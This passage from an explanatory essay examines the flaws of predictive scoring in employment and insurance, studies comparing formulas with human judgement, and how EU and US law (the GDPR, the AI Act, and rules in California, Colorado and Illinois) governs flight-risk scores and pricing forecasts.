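- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded outcome may not be what the organisation cares about.
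- The people it scores may differ from those in the training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups.
- Letting people contest decisions uses up the savings from automation.
- People may change their behaviour just to get a better score.

"Against Predictive Optimization" reports some evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight tools it examines. In 34 of the 56 combinations, however, the evidence is only partial or circumstantial, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance tool that predicts deaths or lapsed policies. The paper attributes this to companies' secrecy and a lack of research, and says it does not mean that the evidence is weak. The concern is reasonable, but for a tool like Velogica the paper gives grounds for suspicion without showing that the tool fails.

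Wang and colleagues want developers and the organisations that use these tools to have to justify them, instead of leaving critics to prove harm each time. They provide 27 questions for developers and argue that those who can't answer them satisfactorily should not go ahead. In their original draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the version published in 2024, they write that the problems cause the practice "to fail on its own terms", because it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

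Wang and colleagues ask for more justification for using a forecast when the consequences are severe, when people have little choice, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of giving an opportunity. By these standards, a holiday advertisement needs little justification, and refusing treatment needs far more than giving a bonus. Withholding training is harder to classify, because whether it counts as a burden or a missed opportunity depends on what the employee could normally expect, so the dispute about baselines arises here too.

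### People guess too

Managers and doctors who don't use a score still have to guess, and research suggests that their guesses are often less accurate than a score. Recht reviews studies that began with parole in the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. The table shows how often Burgess and two prison psychiatrists were right about 1,000 men in Illinois.

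| Who made the prediction | Right about men expected to keep to parole | Right about men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also call a case uncertain, while Burgess made a prediction about everyone. Later studies reached similar results. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 comparisons of formulas with people and found that formulas were at least five percentage points more accurate in 46 percent, about as accurate in 48 percent, and clearly worse in fewer than 6 percent.

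Recht thinks these contests favour formulas almost by definition. The person and the formula get the same information, the question has only a few possible answers, and the judges count how often each is right. Under those rules, the best strategy is to work out how often similar people did what is being predicted, which is what a formula does. The results still matter to an employer or clinic that makes thousands of similar decisions. But a manager can also ask an employee about her plans, which none of these formulas could do.

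More complex systems do not always predict better. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending, no more accurate than people with little or no legal expertise. A simple model that used two facts about each person did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

An employer may quietly cut someone's training because of a manager's bad guess or an accurate model's forecast. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post about a later paper by Wang's group and others, describes introducing a predictive system as a change of policy, which is another reason to compare it with what the organisation did before. A score may be an improvement if it replaces a manager's prejudice, but even an accurate score may make things worse if it gives managers a reason to treat people differently where they previously treated them alike.

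There are also alternatives to using a score or a guess. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules, or lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A company could train everyone after a year's service, or draw lots for a limited number of places. It could not then focus on the people most likely to leave, but in the spa chain the random talks reduced quits at least as clearly as the targeted ones.

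### What disclosure, consent and a right to contest would change

Telling people about a score helps them most when they can act on it. A customer who learns that her insurer charges more because she seems unlikely to switch can shop around, and may prove the forecast wrong. A patient can ask why a doctor refused her. A driver can weigh the discount only if the insurer tells her what the app records and what she would pay without it. An employee who knows the company expects her to leave might ask for a larger bonus, though her colleagues may then act restless to get one too.

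If the company announces that employees who go to job interviews will lose their places on training courses, it makes coercion possible, because staff can now avoid the penalty by not going. Disclosure is still better than secrecy, since staff can complain or look for an employer who treats them better, but the company would have to drop the penalty to remove the wrong.

Consent matters most for the phone-data discount, but it means little if the driver cannot afford to refuse. A patient in pain will probably consent to almost any use of her records. An insurance customer whose policy renews automatically may not have noticed the price, so her payment is weak evidence that she agreed to it. Asking for consent adds nothing in the case of the bonus, because the employee can already refuse it. No employee would knowingly consent to losing training for nothing in return.

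A right to contest is most useful when someone knows a fact that the model does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work Recht discusses, imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken his leg. An employee may know that her long commute will end next month, and a patient may know that she has several prescribers because she has several illnesses. The patient's review should come before any refusal, since she may be in pain while she waits. A driver would need to see the trips used to calculate her score, in case someone else was driving.

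The loyal insurance customer gains much less from an appeal. The forecast that she will stay is probably correct, so she has no error to report. She objects to what the insurer does with the forecast, and a rule on prices such as Britain's addresses that better.

Wang and colleagues point out that a proper right to contest is expensive, because someone has to explain each decision, show people their data and review the appeals. Their example is a Dutch system that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that the parents could not challenge. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over it. The expense is easy to justify before a clinic refuses treatment, but harder to justify for a bonus, where a mistaken score can at most leave someone without an extra payment.

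## What the law allows employers and insurers to do

Employers in the European Union and the United States can currently score staff lawfully on how likely they are to quit. EU employers must first have a legal ground for using the data and tell employees about it. Most US states require little except that employers avoid discrimination. Stricter rules start on 1 January 2027 in California and Colorado, and in December 2027 in the EU. Insurers may also forecast which customers will stay, but many regulators restrict the use of these forecasts in setting prices.

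### Data protection law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the forecast itself, even if nobody acts on it. An employer needs one of the legal grounds the regulation lists. Consent rarely works, because staff can't easily refuse their employer, so the company usually has to show that its interest in retaining staff outweighs the intrusion on their privacy. It must also tell employees what it does with their data, and assess the risks beforehand if the forecasts could seriously affect them. Hewlett-Packard did not tell most employees about its model in 2011, which would break these rules today.

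Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, it must offer safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The restriction applies whether or not the person invokes Article 22, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows.

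A manager who reads a score predicting which employees will quit, and then decides whom to train, is not obviously making a decision "solely" by machine. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. One reason, according to TLT's *Schufa case*, is that SCHUFA would otherwise not have had to explain its method, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know it.

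The court did not say how strongly a client must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". A company that sells flight-risk scores could therefore be making decisions under Article 22 if its clients nearly always withhold promotion from employees with high scores. It probably would not be if they did so for only one in three of those employees.

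The decision must also have a significant enough effect on the person. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this includes decisions that deny someone a job opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage. One cancelled training course may not qualify, but several years without training or promotion could.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for making decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers, and for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. A flight-risk model that managers use to decide whom to promote would count. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile individuals, as a flight-risk model does.

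These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready.

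From that date, an employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system. It must also have trained people oversee the system, check that the data it enters are relevant and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employees who face a serious adverse decision will be able to ask what part the system played. A company that builds its own model, as Hewlett-Packard did, will also take on the developer's duties, which include testing and documenting accuracy. Life and health insurers will have to assess how a high-risk pricing system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

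Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers can still ask staff about their mood, as the Chinese spa chain did.

### Employers in the United States

No general federal law covers these forecasts. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, whether or not they use a score. An employer that buys scores from an outside company may also need to notify employees and get their permission under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers many reports that companies sell about individuals. Most other duties come from state law.

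| State rule | Decisions it covers | What the employer must do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Significant employment decisions made without human involvement | Give notice, explain on request, and usually offer an opt-out or a human appeal | Decisions that an informed person reviews |
| California's SB 947, signed in September 2026 | Discipline and dismissal | Not rely solely on software; have a person corroborate a decision based mainly on it | Training, pay and promotion |
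| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Access to jobs, selection and pay, if a score influences the outcome | Give notice, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, and allow data correction and some human review | Correction of the score itself |
| Illinois's Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | Hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline, dismissal and other terms | Tell employees about the AI and avoid discriminatory effects | Harm that does not discriminate |

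California's privacy regulations are easy for an employer to avoid. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a decision has human involvement if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who looks at a flight-risk score and a personnel file before cutting someone's bonus could meet this test. The regulations also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

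SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, also covers cases in which a person makes the final decision but relies mainly on software. That person must also use other information, such as appraisals or personnel files, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which cites CNBC. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it mainly used AI, describe the data and name someone who can explain the decision. An employer that dismissed people mainly because software rated them likely to quit would have to do all this, but one that stopped training them for the same reason would not. Another law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the same day restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

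Illinois comes closest to protecting the employee who loses her training, because its law covers selection for training. But she would have a legal claim only if the model disadvantaged a protected group, such as women or older workers. The law also forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for such groups, which could affect models that use the length of an employee's commute.

In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly replaced the state's broader 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. It allows human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Employees can't sue under it because only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a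 problem first. When the governor signed the law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

The Colorado law may not cover withheld training either. It covers access to a job, selection for it and pay, but it covers other terms of employment only if they are likely to substantially limit someone's access or opportunity. An employee would have to argue that missing the training met that standard.

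### Insurers

American insurers face older and stricter limits on prices. State laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and many state regulators have objected to price optimisation. In a 2015 white paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, recommended that insurers not adjust a customer's price for reasons unrelated to cost, such as how likely she is to shop around, how she responds to price changes or how likely she is to stay.

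The paper is not binding on any state, and it allows new and existing customers with the same risk to pay different prices temporarily while an insurer phases in a change. Allstate described its Maryland plan as that kind of gradual change, so regulators need to see how an insurer decides how quickly to change each customer's price. An insurer can still forecast which customers will leave in order to plan its budget or choose whom to call.

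The new state AI rules add little protection for insurance customers. California's list of significant decisions does not include insurance. Colorado's does, but SB 26-189 treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an earlier state law on insurance algorithms. That law targets unfair discrimination, so it would not obviously help someone who pays more because she never compares prices.

In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk list leaves out car and home insurance. Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to a renewal price set entirely by a computer, but only if the price has a serious enough effect. The 2018 guidelines give the example of a price so high that it effectively bars someone from a service. An extra €50 on a €500 policy would be unlikely to qualify. In 2023 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, said that repeatedly raising prices for customers because they are unlikely to shop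 around treats them unfairly. This was guidance for national regulators, not a new ban. The UK's renewal-price rule is simpler to apply, because a regulator can compare the renewal price with the price for a new customer without knowing how the insurer forecast anyone's behaviour.

### A score that a manager says he ignored

Suppose a manager sees that an employee has a high flight-risk score, denies her a promotion and says the score had nothing to do with it. For Article 22 to apply, someone would have to show that he relied heavily on the score. California's privacy regulations would probably not apply if he had also studied her file.

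Colorado's draft rules would sometimes require an employer to produce evidence that a score did not influence a decision. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes the version of 6 October. Under that version, a score is presumed to have influenced a decision about a person if it concerned that person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information.

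Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a manager may reach the same conclusion for his own reasons. He is right that a manager's agreement with the model doesn't prove that the model influenced him. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 employees and a manager passes over 100 people, 60 of whom were flagged. If his choices were unrelated to the flags, only about 20 of the 100 would have been flagged. The score might explain the other 40, or the manager might have noticed the same signs that the model uses, such as a lack of recent raises.

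But the presumption is a reasonable starting point, because the employer can collect the evidence and the employee can't. The easiest way to prove that a decision didn't depend on a score is to have managers record their decisions before they see any scores. A company could also give managers only team-wide figures, as the analysts who spoke to SHRM advised, so that no individual score could influence the decision.

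The attorney general's office was still taking comments on the draft in late October. According to Crenshaw, the office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise Crenshaw complains isn't binding.

### A forecast that leads only to an offer

Most of these rules concern people who are refused something, so an employer that uses scores only to offer bonuses has fewer duties. In Colorado it would still have to give notice, because a bonus is pay, but a prominent public notice is enough. It must explain its decision only to people who suffer an adverse outcome. If an employee who got no bonus because she seemed certain to stay found out about the bonuses, she might argue that this was an adverse outcome.

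Colorado's law excludes advertising and marketing. The GDPR seems better suited to protecting customers, because it gives people the right to object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. The company must then stop. So a customer could prevent a phone company from using a forecast to choose her for a sales call, but she would first have to know about the forecast.

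### An inference from lawful data

A company can draw a damaging conclusion from accurate, lawfully collected facts. CompuCredit's customers had in fact paid marriage counsellors, so a right to correct the data would not have helped them. SB 26-189 explicitly excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from the right to correction. For example, an employee can correct the recorded length of her commute, but she can't demand the correction of a prediction that she will quit because of it.

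The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a company to disclose a score, and the data behind it, to the person affected if the score was a principal reason for an adverse outcome. One example is a tenant who must pay a larger deposit because she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of damaging property. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, arguing that people could use the scores to work out how a model operates and cheat it.

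Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed a stronger remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European data protection law gives people much more control over the data a company collects than over what it concludes from them. Their right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain:

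- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. CompuCredit might have met the reliability condition if customers who paid marriage counsellors did default more often, but it would have struggled to explain why seeing a marriage counsellor was an acceptable reason to cut someone's credit. A flight-risk vendor that had never tested its model on new employees would not meet the reliability condition.

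The main objection is that the right would also cover ordinary judgement. A manager's appraisal, a reference and a doctor's prognosis are all hard to verify and can affect important decisions. Data protection law covers a manager's hunch once he types it into a personnel system, but not while he keeps it in his head. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. If every recorded judgement needed a statistical justification, managers would probably stop writing theirs down, and employees would find it harder to learn what their managers thought.

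Limiting the right to rules that an organisation applies to many people would answer most of this objection. The organisation would then have to justify a model once, rather than every remark about a person, and it would have enough cases to test the model's reliability. But an employer could avoid the duty by dropping the model and asking managers to guess who will leave. Research comparing people with formulas suggests that managers' guesses would usually be no more accurate. Employees would also have even less chance of finding out why they lost their training.
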